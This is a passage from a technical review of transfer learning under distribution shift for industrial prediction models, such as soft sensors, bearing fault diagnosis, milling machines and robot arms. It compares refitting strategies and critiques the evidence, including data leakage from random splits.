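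A cause's relation to the output can also change between conditions. In the example, x2 is a cause of the output in every condition, but its coefficient changes in condition B. Dropping x2 lowers the squared error in B by 8 but raises it in the reference condition by 4, so it lowers the average error only if the plant spends more than a third of its time in B. To limit the worst error across these two conditions, giving x2 a coefficient of 0.5 is better than dropping it, because the error is then 2.5 in both.

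Supporters of causal methods can reply that the benefit should appear in the worst case, not in the average. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tests a method that tries to separate causal from non-causal mechanisms. The method's average accuracy across domains was similar to that of the best existing methods, but its accuracy in the worst domain was higher than every baseline's. Nastl and Hardt's results are still evidence against expecting such a benefit from ordinary changes of domain.

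An engineer with labels from past conditions can estimate the effect of dropping a doubtful feature by comparing the model's errors with and without it in each condition. Dropping the feature is most justified when its relation to the output has changed a lot before and no new labels will arrive for some time. If new labels are expected soon, the engineer may be able to keep the feature and refit its coefficient.

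## With few labelled samples, what should be kept and what refitted?

Suppose the plant in the artificial example has moved to condition B and the laboratory has returned five labels. The true relation is now 3 x1 − x2 plus noise, but the reference predictor still computes 3 x1 + 2 x2. For each coefficient, the engineer can keep the old value, drop the term or refit the coefficient by least squares.

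Refitting has a cost even when the model has the right form, because noise in the labels gets into the coefficients. With independent standard normal inputs, refitting p coefficients on n labels adds an expected

noise variance × p / (n − p − 1)

to the squared error. Dar and Baraniuk (2020), in *Double Double Descent*, prove a more general formula, which also covers mistakes in the coefficients that the engineer does not refit:

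expected squared error = (n − 1)/(n − p − 1) × (noise variance + s),

where s is the sum of the squared mistakes in the kept and dropped coefficients. The table applies it to condition B with five labels. The excess error is the part above the noise variance of 0.25.

| Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Expected excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 3 | Keep 2 | 9 |
| Keep 3 | Drop | 1 |
| Refit | Refit | 0.25 |
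| Keep 3 | Refit | 0.083 |
| Refit | Keep 2 | 12.1 |

Keeping the sound coefficient and refitting only the stale one gives a third as much excess error as refitting both. Refitting the wrong one is worse than refitting neither, because the stale term 2 x2 then acts like extra noise with a variance of 9, and five labels are too few to average it out.

In condition C, where the term 2 x2 still holds and 3 x1 does not, the opposite choice is right. If the engineer keeps 2 x2 and replaces 3 x1 with a constant estimated from the five labels, the expected excess error is 0.05. Refitting the coefficient of x2 as well would raise it to 0.2.

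With only three labels in condition B, refitting both coefficients has an infinite expected error, because the three input pairs sometimes lie almost on a line and the fitted coefficients can then be enormous. Keeping the coefficient on x1 and refitting the one on x2 has an expected error of only 0.25.

### How stale can a coefficient be?

Suppose the coefficient of x1 has also moved, by an amount δ. Freezing it at 3 then causes a bias, while refitting it adds variance. By Dar and Baraniuk's formula, freezing is better as long as

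δ² < noise variance / (n − p − 1),

where p counts all the coefficients in the full refit. With five labels, the limit for δ is about 0.35. It falls to 0.12 with 20 labels and 0.05 with 100, so an old coefficient that is worth keeping at first may be worth refitting later.

The right-hand side of this inequality is also the variance of a refitted coefficient, so the largest change worth ignoring is as big as the typical error in measuring it. With five labels, an engineer could easily detect that the coefficient of x2 has moved by 3, but couldn't tell whether the coefficient of x1 has moved by 0.3 or 0.4. To judge the smaller change, the engineer has to rely on past conditions or the physics of the process, as in the search for consistent features.

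If the engineer will not refit a term, they can use a similar comparison to choose between keeping and dropping it. Keeping it is better only if the squared error in the old coefficient is smaller than the square of the true new coefficient. For x2 in condition B, the squared error is 9 and the square of the true coefficient is 1, so dropping the term is better.

Dar and Baraniuk split the error in an old coefficient into bias from the changed relation and variance from the finite reference data. In the example, 1,000 reference labels would give a variance of only 0.00025 per coefficient, so the bias matters far more. In their simulations, with 120 coefficients, 20 new samples and 50 reference samples, transferring more coefficients reduced the error when the old and new relations were similar and increased it when they were very different. The best set to transfer could also change with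 the number of coefficients being refitted, which is why they describe successful transfer as fragile.

### Pulling coefficients towards their old values

An engineer doesn't have to choose between freezing a coefficient and refitting it freely. Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, analyse a regression that penalises departures from the reference coefficients. In the simplest case, it minimises

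sum of squared errors on the new labels + w × sum of squared changes in the coefficients.

Setting w to zero gives an ordinary refit, and a very large w keeps the coefficients close to their old values. The best w is the noise variance divided by the expected squared difference between an old coefficient and the true new one. If the noise variance is 0.25 and the engineer expects a coefficient to have changed by about 0.5, w is 1. With five labels, the estimate is then roughly five sixths new data and one sixth old value. If the expected change is only 0.1, w is 25 and the proportions are reversed.

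One penalty for all coefficients works poorly when only some of them have changed. In condition B the average squared change is 4.5, so the best w is 0.056 and the expected excess error is about 0.22. This is hardly better than the 0.25 from refitting both coefficients, because a penalty weak enough to let the coefficient of x2 change also barely constrains the coefficient of x1.

The natural alternative to pulling the coefficients towards their old values is ridge regression on the new labels alone, which pulls them towards zero. Dar and colleagues prove that pulling towards the old values is better if the new coefficients' expected squared distance from them is smaller than their expected squared distance from zero. In condition B these squared distances are 9 and 10, so the old values are barely a better starting point than zero. The result assumes that the engineer knows both the noise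 variance and how much the coefficients tend to change.

A penalty on the absolute size of the changes suits condition B better, because it can set some changes to exactly zero and allow others to be large. *TransFusion* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses such a penalty for regressions with many inputs and several reference conditions. It first fits all conditions together, penalising differences between each reference condition's coefficients and the new condition's. It then averages the fitted coefficients and uses the new labels to correct the average, with another penalty on the absolute size of the correction.

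Suppose only s of p inputs matter. On n new labels alone, the lasso (regression with a penalty on absolute coefficients) has a squared coefficient error of order s log p / n. With N samples in total, the method of He and colleagues achieves

s log p / N + the smaller of h² and h √(log p / n),

where h is the total absolute change in the coefficients, averaged over the reference conditions. If reference data are plentiful, the first term almost vanishes and h decides whether transfer is worthwhile. The inputs may be correlated differently in each condition.

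These rates leave out constant factors, and the proof requires n to be at least of order s log p, which is about 23 for 5 relevant inputs out of 100. One coefficient change of 3 also adds as much to h as 30 changes of 0.1, so a large change in a single coefficient can remove the predicted gain.

### Which layers of a neural network to refit

A neural network usually has far more weights than there are labels from the new condition, so engineers tend to keep or refit whole layers. Refitting only the last layer, which turns the representation into a prediction, takes the least computation. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights from their reference values. The usual argument for refitting the last layers is that early layers compute general features, such as edges in an image, while later ones are specific to the task.

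Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best layers to refit depend on the type of shift. They refitted one block of an image classifier at a time and froze the rest. On photographs with added blur or noise, refitting the first block gave almost 3 percentage points higher accuracy than refitting everything. Refitting the early layers helped even with one labelled image per class, and its advantage over refitting everything shrank with more labels. Refitting the last layer was best when the images stayed the same but the class labels were swapped. Refitting a middle block was best when each class contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables.

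Two datasets with natural shifts gave similar results. In Camelyon17, the lymph node images from the disagreement tests, the new condition is a hospital with different lighting. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use, which differ between regions and years. The table shows accuracy in the new condition.

| Part refitted | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 35.5% |
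| All layers | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| First layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

If the same pattern holds for soft sensors, it would be best to refit the early layers when an instrument is replaced and the last layer when the relation between inputs and output changes. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing the layers automatically from the gradients of the training loss. This method could outperform full fine-tuning but did not beat choosing the best layers by hand. They set the learning rate and stopping point using further labels from the new condition, which an operator with few labels may not have.

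### Small changes to all the weights

It is less clear that early and late layers have such distinct roles in models of physical dynamics. In *Using the Subset Extended Kalman Filter to Adapt Pre-Trained Neural Network Models*, Hammond, Korgel and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated spring and a small rig with two heaters. The spring network learned from 100,000 simulated samples to predict a weight's position over the next 20 seconds. In the new conditions, the mass, damping, stiffness or outside force differed by about 10%. The heater network learned from a year of simulated data and then predicted the real rig's temperatures.

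Their method treats every weight as an uncertain quantity, centred at first on its reference value. After each new measurement, it compares the prediction with the measured value. For a single weight, the correction is

change in weight = prediction error × P H / (H² P + R),

where P is the variance of the weight, H is how strongly the prediction responds to it, and R is the variance of the measurement noise. If P and R are equal and H is 1, the weight moves far enough to remove half the error. In a linear model whose true coefficients stay fixed, this gives the same result as the squared penalty above, with R divided by the initial P as the penalty weight. A large network would need an enormous table of variances, so the method updates only a subset of the weights at each step.

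Hammond and colleagues report that fine-tuning matched the reference model's accuracy with as little as 1% of the original data. For the spring, however, 1% is 1,000 samples, and a network trained from scratch on that many did about as well. Fine-tuning helped most with 10 samples, where training from scratch gave an error 6.6 times as large.

On the heater rig, with between half an hour and 24 hours of readings, there was only weak evidence that fine-tuning gave a lower error than training from scratch. The difference was not significant in one statistical test (p = 0.389) and marginally significant in another (p = 0.038). Fine-tuning did reduce the gap between training and test error in both systems.

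Two standard optimisers made small weight changes across all layers, while the Kalman filter changed only a few neurons, in both early and late layers. The gap between training and test error was statistically the same for all three methods, and the fine-tuned weights always stayed close to the reference weights. Hammond and colleagues recommend adapting all layers, but they did not test a network with some layers frozen. Their results therefore support staying close to the reference predictor more than they support any particular choice of layers.

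The method assumes that the two systems obey equations of the same form and that their inputs largely overlap. It also assumes that the reference model is well trained and that there is too little new data to train another one. Condition C would violate the overlap assumption.

In *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) compared updates to a network at a 660-megawatt coal-fired power station. The network estimated the drop in flue-gas pressure across an air preheater from six temperatures and two oxygen readings. A model from January failed in early April, when its daily error had exceeded twice its original test error three times in a row. They updated it with two batches of recent data, each covering five or eight days, and tested it on the rest of April. The table gives the root mean squared error, which was about 0.038 on the original test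 data.

| Update | Two five-day batches | Two eight-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of updated networks | 0.0564 | 0.0652 |
| All layers | 0.0674 | 0.0384 |
| Last layer only | 0.0400 | 0.0537 |

Ashraf and colleagues call the ensemble the most accurate for five-day batches, but by their figures the last-layer update was better. In those results, refitting less of the model worked better when there was less data, as expected from the bias-variance trade-off. However, the study covers only one failure at one plant. The comparison also includes no model trained from scratch, so we can't tell whether transfer helped. Nor were labels scarce, since ten days of readings at eight-minute intervals make about 1,800 samples.

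### Learning new features beside the old ones

Refitting only the last layer fails if the old representation has discarded something that the new condition needs. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, keep the old representation frozen and train a second, smaller network beside it. A final layer then predicts from both sets of features:

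prediction = (weights × old features) + (weights × new features).

If the old features are useful, the new ones only have to supply what is missing. Otherwise, the final layer can give the old features little weight, and the second network can learn the whole relation.

Their theorem compares residual feature integration with training from scratch when the relation is smooth. With four inputs and a smoothness of about 2 (roughly, two well-behaved derivatives), the excess squared error of training from scratch shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled samples. Residual feature integration matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors and an added term equal to the number of old features divided by n. If the part that the old features miss is a tenth as large, and the engineer sizes the new network accordingly, the 1/√n term in its bound also falls to about a tenth.

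The experiments compared the method against training without transfer and against a linear probe, which trains only a linear last layer on the old features. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, STL-10 has similar photographs at a higher resolution, and USPS and MNIST contain handwritten digits. The last two rows are results for classifying product reviews.

| Transfer | No transfer | Linear probe | Residual feature integration |
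|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 38.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 18.3% | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 48.7% | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| Clip art to sketches | 18.9% | 18.3% | 20.3% |
| USPS to MNIST | 62.1% | 67.0% | 70.0% |
| Books to kitchen products | 71.7% | 66.7% | 72.7% |
| DVDs to electronics | 68.5% | 66.1% | 70.3% |

In the first row, the method avoided most of the harm caused by the linear probe, but it was still 2.2 percentage points worse than no transfer. The standard deviations were below 0.4 points, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

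This result does not contradict the theorem, despite the paper's title. The theorem describes how fast the worst-case error shrinks as labels accumulate, ignoring constant factors. In the first row, the method's error rate was 45.6% against 43.4%, about 5% higher in relative terms, and a method that was always 5% worse would still satisfy the theorem. The proof also covers squared error and a perfectly trained network, whereas the experiment used classification and ordinary training. An operator with a few dozen labels therefore cannot rely on the theorem as a guarantee for a particular model.

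Xu and colleagues' method matched training from scratch even when the reference model was very bad. When they randomly changed 80% of the labels in the reference data, both reached 56.6% accuracy, while the linear probe reached 19.5%. With 40% of the labels changed, the old features were still useful, and their method reached 66.2%, compared with 56.1% from scratch.

It can also use inputs that the reference model lacked. One test started from a model of gene activity in single cells and added each cell's position in a lymph node to identify the region of tissue. With 1,000 labelled cells, the F1 score was about 0.52, compared with 0.47 for a model trained from scratch and below 0.3 with the old features alone. A plant faces a similar situation when it installs a new instrument after training its soft sensor.

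In *SMART Fine-tuning Factor Augmented Neural Lasso*, Chai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the reference predictor's output as an extra input to a new model, which learns how the new output depends on it and on a few other variables. The reference predictor can be a black box. If the new output is 1.2 times the reference predictor's output at every point, the new model has to learn only one number.

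The theory of Chai and colleagues predicts that transfer speeds up learning when reference data are plentiful and the remaining correction is simpler than the original relation. Otherwise, the error shrinks at the same rate as without transfer. In condition B, the correction is −3 x2. An engineer who knows that it involves only x2 needs to fit one coefficient, with an estimation error of 0.083. If the correction may involve both inputs, the estimation error is 0.25, the same as when refitting both coefficients.

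### Letting held-out labels decide

The engineer can also hold back some new labels and use them to compare all the candidates, including the model trained only on data from the new conditions. Huang and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer for Conditional Flow Matching*, tested this safeguard with models that predict the whole distribution of an output. One version froze the reference representation. Another adapted it, with a penalty on changes in the features it computes but not on weight changes that leave those features the same.

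The tests used two real datasets, with 40 runs on each. In the first, the models predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting, with 6,000 copper-based compounds as reference data and 256 iron-based ones as new data. In the second, they predicted diamond prices, with 12,000 reference samples and 2,048 new ones of a different cut. Lower scores are better, and a run counts as harmed if transfer did worse than the model fitted only to the new data.

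| Method | Score, materials | Runs harmed | Score, diamonds | Runs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-condition-only model | 0.318 | – | 0.0691 | – |
| Frozen representation | 0.412 | 40 | 0.0660 | 2 |
| Adapted representation | 0.351 | 35 | 0.0636 | 0 |
| Adapted, with held-out check | 0.318 | 0 | 0.0637 | 0 |

On the materials, the check rejected transfer in every run. On the diamonds, it accepted transfer in 39 of 40 runs and kept nearly all the gain.

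Huang and Huang also prove a stricter guarantee. Their cautious rule uses a transferred model only if its average held-out score beats that of the new-condition-only model by more than

2A √(log(2M/δ) / (2n)),

where A is the range of possible scores, M is the number of candidates, n is now the number of held-out labels, and δ is the accepted probability of a wrong result. With two candidates and δ at 5%, the margin is 94% of the range for 10 held-out labels, 54% for 30 and 30% for 100. With tens of labels, the rule would therefore almost always choose the new-condition-only model, even when transfer would have helped. The gain on the diamonds was only 0.0055, so the experiments probably used a looser comparison.

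Comparing average errors has no such guarantee, but it can still detect large failures. If the candidates in condition B are the old predictor and the true relation, a single held-out label is enough to rank them correctly 90% of the time. If the only mistake is a shift of 0.35 in the coefficient of x1, one label is enough only 61% of the time, and it would take about 40 labels for the average difference in squared error to reach twice its standard error.

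Holding out labels also leaves fewer for fitting. With 20 labels in condition B, refitting both coefficients gives a loss of 0.029, but holding out half of them raises the loss to 0.071. With five labels, holding out two leaves three, which is too few to refit both coefficients safely. The split worsens the new-condition-only model most because that model has the most to learn, so the comparison can favour transfer more than it would with all the labels.

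Leave-one-out cross-validation wastes fewer labels. The engineer fits each candidate on all labels but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for every label. The test errors are not independent, so Huang and Huang's guarantee doesn't apply. If the list of candidates is long, one is also likely to do well by luck. With five labels, it is safer to compare two or three candidates chosen in advance, such as the old predictor, the version with one refitted coefficient, and a model fitted only to data from the new condition. If more labels are coming, the engineer can test the candidates on each one before adding it to the training data.

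## When has transfer to a new condition helped, and when has it hurt?

Accuracy figures from different transfer studies are hard to compare. A reader needs to know what changed between the conditions, how many labels from the new condition the model received, and how well a model trained on those labels alone did. The reader also needs to know whether the test data came from machines or runs that were absent from training. Fault-diagnosis studies often make the mistake of testing on data from the same machines or runs used in training.

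### How random splits inflate accuracy

In a typical bearing study, researchers record the vibration of a few dozen bearings, cut each recording into many short windows and label every window with its bearing's state. If they split the windows at random, the training and test sets both contain windows from every bearing. A network that had learned only to tell 32 bearings apart, not to recognize damage, would label all their test windows correctly but would have to guess on a 33rd bearing.

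Overlapping windows make this worse. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (Alam, Ahsan and Raman, 2025) uses recordings from Paderborn University, cut into windows of 10,000 readings that each share half their readings with the next. In one of its splits, every class divides almost exactly 80 to 20 between training and test windows, as a random split would produce. If the split was random, about 96% of the test windows would share half their readings with at least one training window. The reported 96% accuracy on this split is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would work on new bearings.

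Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, report that this data leakage is common. One review found it possible in 40 of 41 studies that used the popular bearing data from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). Another found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025, and most had the same flaw. When researchers switched to stricter splits, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60%.

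Training on fewer bearings could explain part of that fall. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set, and the model still did worse on unseen bearings. They also found that the number of different bearings in the training data was decisive for performance on new ones.

Even when the data are split by operating condition, a model can be tested on the same bearings it was trained on. The Paderborn data, for example, cover 32 bearings, each measured 20 times in each of four conditions (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026, *FactoryNet*). What the model learns about individual bearings is useless in a plant, because nobody has a recording of a healthy bearing's future fault.

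Pretrained models can have a similar problem. According to *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026), the few labelled samples used to test an earlier model, UniFault, came from its pretraining data.

### How much of the gain comes from the new labels?

*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between all 12 ordered pairs of the four Paderborn conditions, labelled A to D. The method trains a forecaster to predict each vibration reading from earlier ones. It cuts the signal where the forecast is badly wrong, describes each piece by how it departed from the forecast, and groups similar pieces into a small vocabulary of patterns. A classifier uses the sequence of patterns to decide whether the bearing is healthy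 or has a damaged inner or outer ring.

Without any adaptation, accuracy in the new condition averaged 67.6%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across the pairs. Most of this spread comes from condition A. Accuracy averaged 90% for transfers among B, C and D, but 45% for the six transfers into or out of A. From A to D it was 30%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common states.

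A classifier retrained on 5% of the new labels, or about 400 windows, averaged 91.1%. Retraining the forecaster as well, on unlabelled signals from the new condition, raised the average to 94.4%. TSLANet, a network that Abeywickrama and colleagues fine-tuned in full, reached 90.8%.

Most of this improvement came from the new data, and reference knowledge added about one percentage point. In a second set of runs, a model whose forecaster, vocabulary and classifier all came from the new condition reached 90.5% accuracy with the same 5% of labels. Keeping the reference forecaster and vocabulary gave 91.4%, and refitting only the vocabulary gave 91.7%. In three of the 12 pairs, keeping both reference parts gave lower accuracy than the new-condition-only model, by up to 2.6 points.

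The 94.4% comes from the first set of runs, so it isn't safe to compare it with the 90.5%. Apparently the same method scored 75.8% in the first set and 87.7% in the second when transferring from A to C. Abeywickrama and colleagues also don't say whether they split the data by bearing. If the 400 labelled windows included some from every bearing in the test set, 400 labels would probably help less with a new bearing.

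These shifts would have been hard to detect from single windows without labels. The classifier's confidence separated new windows from reference windows barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.53. Distance from known patterns did better, at 0.67, but a threshold that caught 95% of the new windows would also have flagged 72% of the reference windows.

A model might need fewer new labels if its training had prepared it for adaptation. Meta-learning attempts this by practising on many related tasks. One method, Reptile, copies the current weights φ, trains the copy for a few steps on one task to obtain θ, and then updates the original weights:

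φ ← φ + β(θ − φ),

where β sets the size of the update. Averaged over many tasks, these updates move φ towards a starting point from which a few steps are enough for each task. A related method, FOMAML, tests the adapted copy on further samples from the task and uses that error to decide how to change φ.

*Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (Myren, Parikh and Klein, 2026) compared both methods with ordinary training followed by fine-tuning. The networks classified five-second recordings by whether they contained an earthquake. The training tasks combined real noise with simulated earthquakes that had different sources and ground structures. The test tasks were simulations unlike those in training, plus 35 sets of real earthquakes.

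Meta-learning usually adapted in fewer steps and overfitted less than ordinary fine-tuning. It helped most with few labels, small networks and real earthquakes. With more labels and larger networks, fine-tuning did about as well. The largest network had only about 274,000 weights, so the results may not apply to much larger models.

On the real earthquakes, both kinds of transfer did better than training from scratch when the reference model had been trained on at most 20 samples per class from each task and there were at least five new labels per class. Training from scratch did better when the reference model had been trained on many more samples per task. Myren and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models need more new data to adapt to a very different condition. However, the models trained from scratch also seem to have received more new labels in those runs, so the comparison may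 be uneven.

The accuracy figures are also for the best of up to 20 fine-tuning steps, which an operator could not identify without extra labelled data. Reporting the best step probably favours ordinary fine-tuning, which lost more accuracy when it ran too long.

More varied training tasks helped only if they were closer to the test tasks. Giving more weight to unusual training tasks improved accuracy on the real earthquakes, which resembled them, but reduced it on the simulated test tasks, which did not. An engineer choosing among past conditions should therefore prefer those similar to the new condition over the most varied set.

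### Transfer to a different machine

In *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap*, Bouaziz, Ostertag and Demasles (September 2026) moved a forecasting model from one computer-controlled milling machine to another. The model predicts sensor readings up to 16 seconds ahead from recent readings and the planned spindle speed and feeds. The new machine shared only ten of the original's 17 sensor channels. The task needs no manual labelling because the true readings arrive within seconds.

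The table gives the root mean squared error and R-squared on the new machine. An R-squared of zero means the forecasts are no better than always predicting the new machine's average, and a negative value means they are worse. The adapted versions were trained on the first part of each run and then used to forecast the rest.

| Model | Data from the new machine | Error | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
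| Early version | none | 0.612 | −0.24 |
| Early version | first 10% of each run | 0.540 | 0.05 |
| Early version | first 20% of each run | 0.520 | 0.17 |
| Final version | none | 0.546 | 0.01 |
| Final version with rescaled windows | none | 0.495 | 0.19 |
| iTransformer with rescaled windows | none | 0.498 | – |
| Repeating the last reading | none | 0.654 | – |

Bouaziz and colleagues measured the improvement from adaptation before choosing the final version, so they call it diagnostic and say it needs to be measured again. They also point out that the study covers only one machine of each kind and seven runs on the new one. Shuffling the planned commands changed the early version's error by less than 0.005, so that version barely used them on the new machine. The comparison includes no model trained only on the new machine, so it doesn't show whether transfer was worthwhile.

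Rescaling may have helped more than adaptation. It subtracts each window's mean, divides by the window's standard deviation, and reverses both steps in the forecast. This reduced the final version's error to 0.495 without any training on the new machine. Most of the gain came from channels whose usual level differs between machines. The error in the vertical axis current fell from 0.84 to 0.20, while the errors in spindle current and torque rose slightly.

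The rescaling also worsened the model's uncertainty estimates. Its 90% intervals contained 87% of the true readings, compared with 95% without rescaling. The worst errors came when the spindle started after a standstill. The readings before the start had almost no spread, so the model predicted an extremely narrow range.

Some apparent shifts were only differences in units. One machine recorded power in watts and the other in kilowatts, and feeds differed by a factor of 60 and spindle speeds by a factor of 6. Bouaziz and colleagues corrected all three before training, but in a plant, an uncorrected mismatch could look like a large change in the process.

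Petersen and colleagues tested transfer between two real robot arms, a UR3 and a KUKA KR10, that pick up parts and put them down elsewhere. The first task was to recognise the current stage of the cycle from the tool's position and velocity. A model trained only on simulated arms reached 76% of the accuracy of a model trained on real UR3 data, and 67% on the KR10.

Real data from the other robot helped less than simulation. On a different measure, the F1 score averaged over the stages, training on simulation gave 0.41 on both robots, while training on the other real robot gave 0.23 on the UR3 and 0.15 on the KR10. The real robots ran different programs, with cycles of 16 and 26.5 seconds, and the simulated arms covered a wider range of sizes and speeds. Simple rescaling helped here too. Standardising each cycle by its own mean and spread raised the scores for transfer between the real robots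 to about 0.40.

Faults were harder to transfer than stages. Detectors trained on simulated faults did not reliably detect real ones, and aligning the features did not help. Petersen and colleagues then adjusted the simulator to match the motor current during one payload fault on the UR3. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.61 to between 0.91 and 0.98. However, the adjustment required real recordings of the same fault and did not carry over to the KR10.

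Adding real training data sometimes made fault detection worse. On the KR10 robot, a detector trained on half of one recording session scored 0.90 on the other half. Adding the robot's other recordings to the training data lowered the score to 0.80. This is negative transfer, because the first detector was trained only on data from the new condition and both detectors use the same algorithm. On the UR3, adding the robot's other recordings raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04, but then adding the KR10's recordings as well lowered it by 0.02 to 0.10.

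Petersen and colleagues suggest a cause similar to leakage in bearing data. Most of the added episodes, 68% on the KR10 and 77% on the UR3, came from sessions that were entirely healthy or entirely faulty. A detector can fit such data by recognising the session, but this does not help in a session that contains both healthy and faulty episodes.

Pretraining on simulation may still reduce the need for real data. One network needed about 352 real episodes to reach 90% of the best accuracy at recognising stages when trained from scratch, and 177 after pretraining. The results varied so irregularly with the choice of episodes that Petersen and colleagues do not count this reduction as a finding.

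### Models pretrained on many datasets

Another approach is to pretrain one large model on data from many machines and adapt it wherever labels are scarce. In *FreqCondNorm*, Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng (2026) pretrained a transformer on five public datasets of bearings, gearboxes and aircraft engines. It learned to fill in hidden parts of the signals and to give similar features to signals recorded from the same machine at different times. They compared the transformer with a convolutional network trained from scratch on each dataset.

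The table shows accuracy with all the labels. For the last column, the pretraining data excluded each dataset being tested, and only a linear last layer was trained on that dataset's labels.

| Dataset | From scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Unseen in pretraining, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU bearings | 92.8% | 99.2% | 73.7% |
| MFPT bearings | 99.2% | 96.6% | 82.9% |
| UOC18 gearbox | 99.3% | 99.7% | 12.1% |

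Only the last column shows results for pretrained features on a new dataset, where they did worse than training from scratch every time. Raounak and colleagues emphasise that the model reached 82.1% on the unseen MFPT dataset without any layer being trained on it. But the network trained from scratch reached 99.2%, although the dataset has only 117 labelled samples. The features from the other datasets were almost useless for the gearbox, probably because gearbox vibration differs from bearing vibration and the pretraining data included no other gearbox.

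Pretraining did not consistently help when labels were few. On the CWRU dataset, the pretrained model scored 79.3% with 5% of the labels, while the network trained from scratch scored 81.7%. The two were practically equal with 10% of the labels, and the pretrained model led by 96.2% to 93.1% with 50%. The pretraining data included unlabelled CWRU signals, so this was not a fully new condition. Pretraining helped on the other two datasets, doubling accuracy with 1% of the gearbox labels and adding 15.7 percentage points with 10% of the MFPT labels.

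The pretrained model was worse than the baseline at predicting how long a machine would last, with about twice the mean absolute error for bearings and 43% more for engines. Raounak and colleagues explain that their pretraining favours features that stay the same throughout a machine's life, while this task needs features that change as the machine wears.

An operator with several pretrained models could use a few labelled samples to choose among them. *Data-Efficient Motor Condition Monitoring with Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) proposes scoring how well each model's features suit those samples, then fine-tuning only the highest-scoring model. That model should still be compared with one trained from scratch.

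Pretrained models for ordinary tables, such as TabPFN, are further advanced. They take labelled samples as input and predict the missing labels without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that over the previous year such models overtook boosted trees as the most accurate predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. These benchmarks do not show how accurate the models are under a new condition. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the models' developers assume the training and test data follow the same distribution.

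*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, on 14 datasets with a shift between training and test data. The effect on accuracy ranged from harmless to catastrophic. The tests measured accuracy under a shift, but not how much a few labels from the new condition would improve it. An operator could give TabPFN the reference samples, the new samples or both, then compare each set of predictions with held-out labels.

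### How the evidence differs by type of shift

The studies above differ in how well they isolate the effect of transfer.

| Study | What changed | New-condition-only model | Separation of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abeywickrama and colleagues | Operating condition of the bearings | Yes | No split by bearing described |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Machine and set of sensors | No | New machine, but the same runs for adaptation and testing |
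| Petersen and colleagues, fault detection | Robot, program and session | Yes | Separate halves of one session |
| Myren and colleagues | Earthquake signals and ground structure | Yes, perhaps with more labels | Separate samples from each new task |
| Raounak and colleagues | Type of machine, sensor and sampling rate | Yes | Separate runs |

None of these studies measures how much of the lost accuracy came from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation (concept shift). Researchers have looked at this more closely in tabular data, where Jiashuo Liu and colleagues found in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023) that concept shift accounted for most of the accuracy losses they observed. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) studies one pretrained model with the same software, which applies the method of Cai and colleagues described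 earlier. No newer count of causes across many datasets seems to have replaced the 2023 one. That count may not apply to industry, since a plant with better instruments could have the same physical changes but fewer concept shifts.

A shift can also harm a predictor without raising its error. *TabReD* (2024) notes that the error can fall after a shift if the output becomes easier to predict. Suppose the noise variance in the artificial example falls from 0.25 to 0.10 while the coefficient of x2 changes by 0.3. The reference predictor's squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.19, but a model with the right coefficient would reach 0.10. Only a comparison with a model fitted to the new condition would reveal this difference of 0.09.

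Under covariate shift within the reference support, models often seem to need little repair. Retraining barely helped in Oda's simulation, and reweighting existing data was enough in one of the census tests by Cai and colleagues. There is little evidence from industry, because studies of real machines rarely establish that the relation between inputs and output stayed the same. The easy transfers among bearing conditions B, C and D may be cases of this kind of shift, but nobody has shown that they are.

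Results are more mixed when the inputs move outside the reference support. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the growth in error varied widely in such cases. Transfer worked better when engineers could bring the conditions closer together with a transformation, such as resampling a bearing signal by shaft angle. Rescaling may have done the same for the milling machines and robots, though those studies did not check whether the supports overlapped. Overlap is hard to define for raw signals because a window of several thousand readings almost never repeats exactly, so it has to be judged on features computed from the window.

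There is the least evidence on transfer under concept shift with few labels. In the clearest success, Hammond and colleagues used a simulated spring and found that fine-tuning on ten samples did far better than training from scratch. Transfer hurt in Huang and Huang's test on superconductors, but they did not separate concept shift from a change in the inputs. None of the industrial studies above combines a confirmed concept shift, a few dozen new labels, a comparison with a model trained only on the new condition, and test data from separate machines.

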